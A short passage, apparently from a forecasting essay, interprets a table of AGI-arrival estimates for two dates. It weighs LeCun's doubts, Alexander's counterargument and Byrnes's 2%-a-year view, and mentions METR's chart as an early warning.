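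The third row's figures are generous because they count AGI as arriving as soon as someone invents a new approach. Even so, LeCun's doubt lowers the forecast considerably at both dates, and Alexander's argument reverses only part of that drop. At 2% a year, Byrnes's view adds little to the forecast for either date. It matters more for 2027, when the other routes have had less time to succeed, and for anyone relying on METR's chart for a warning.
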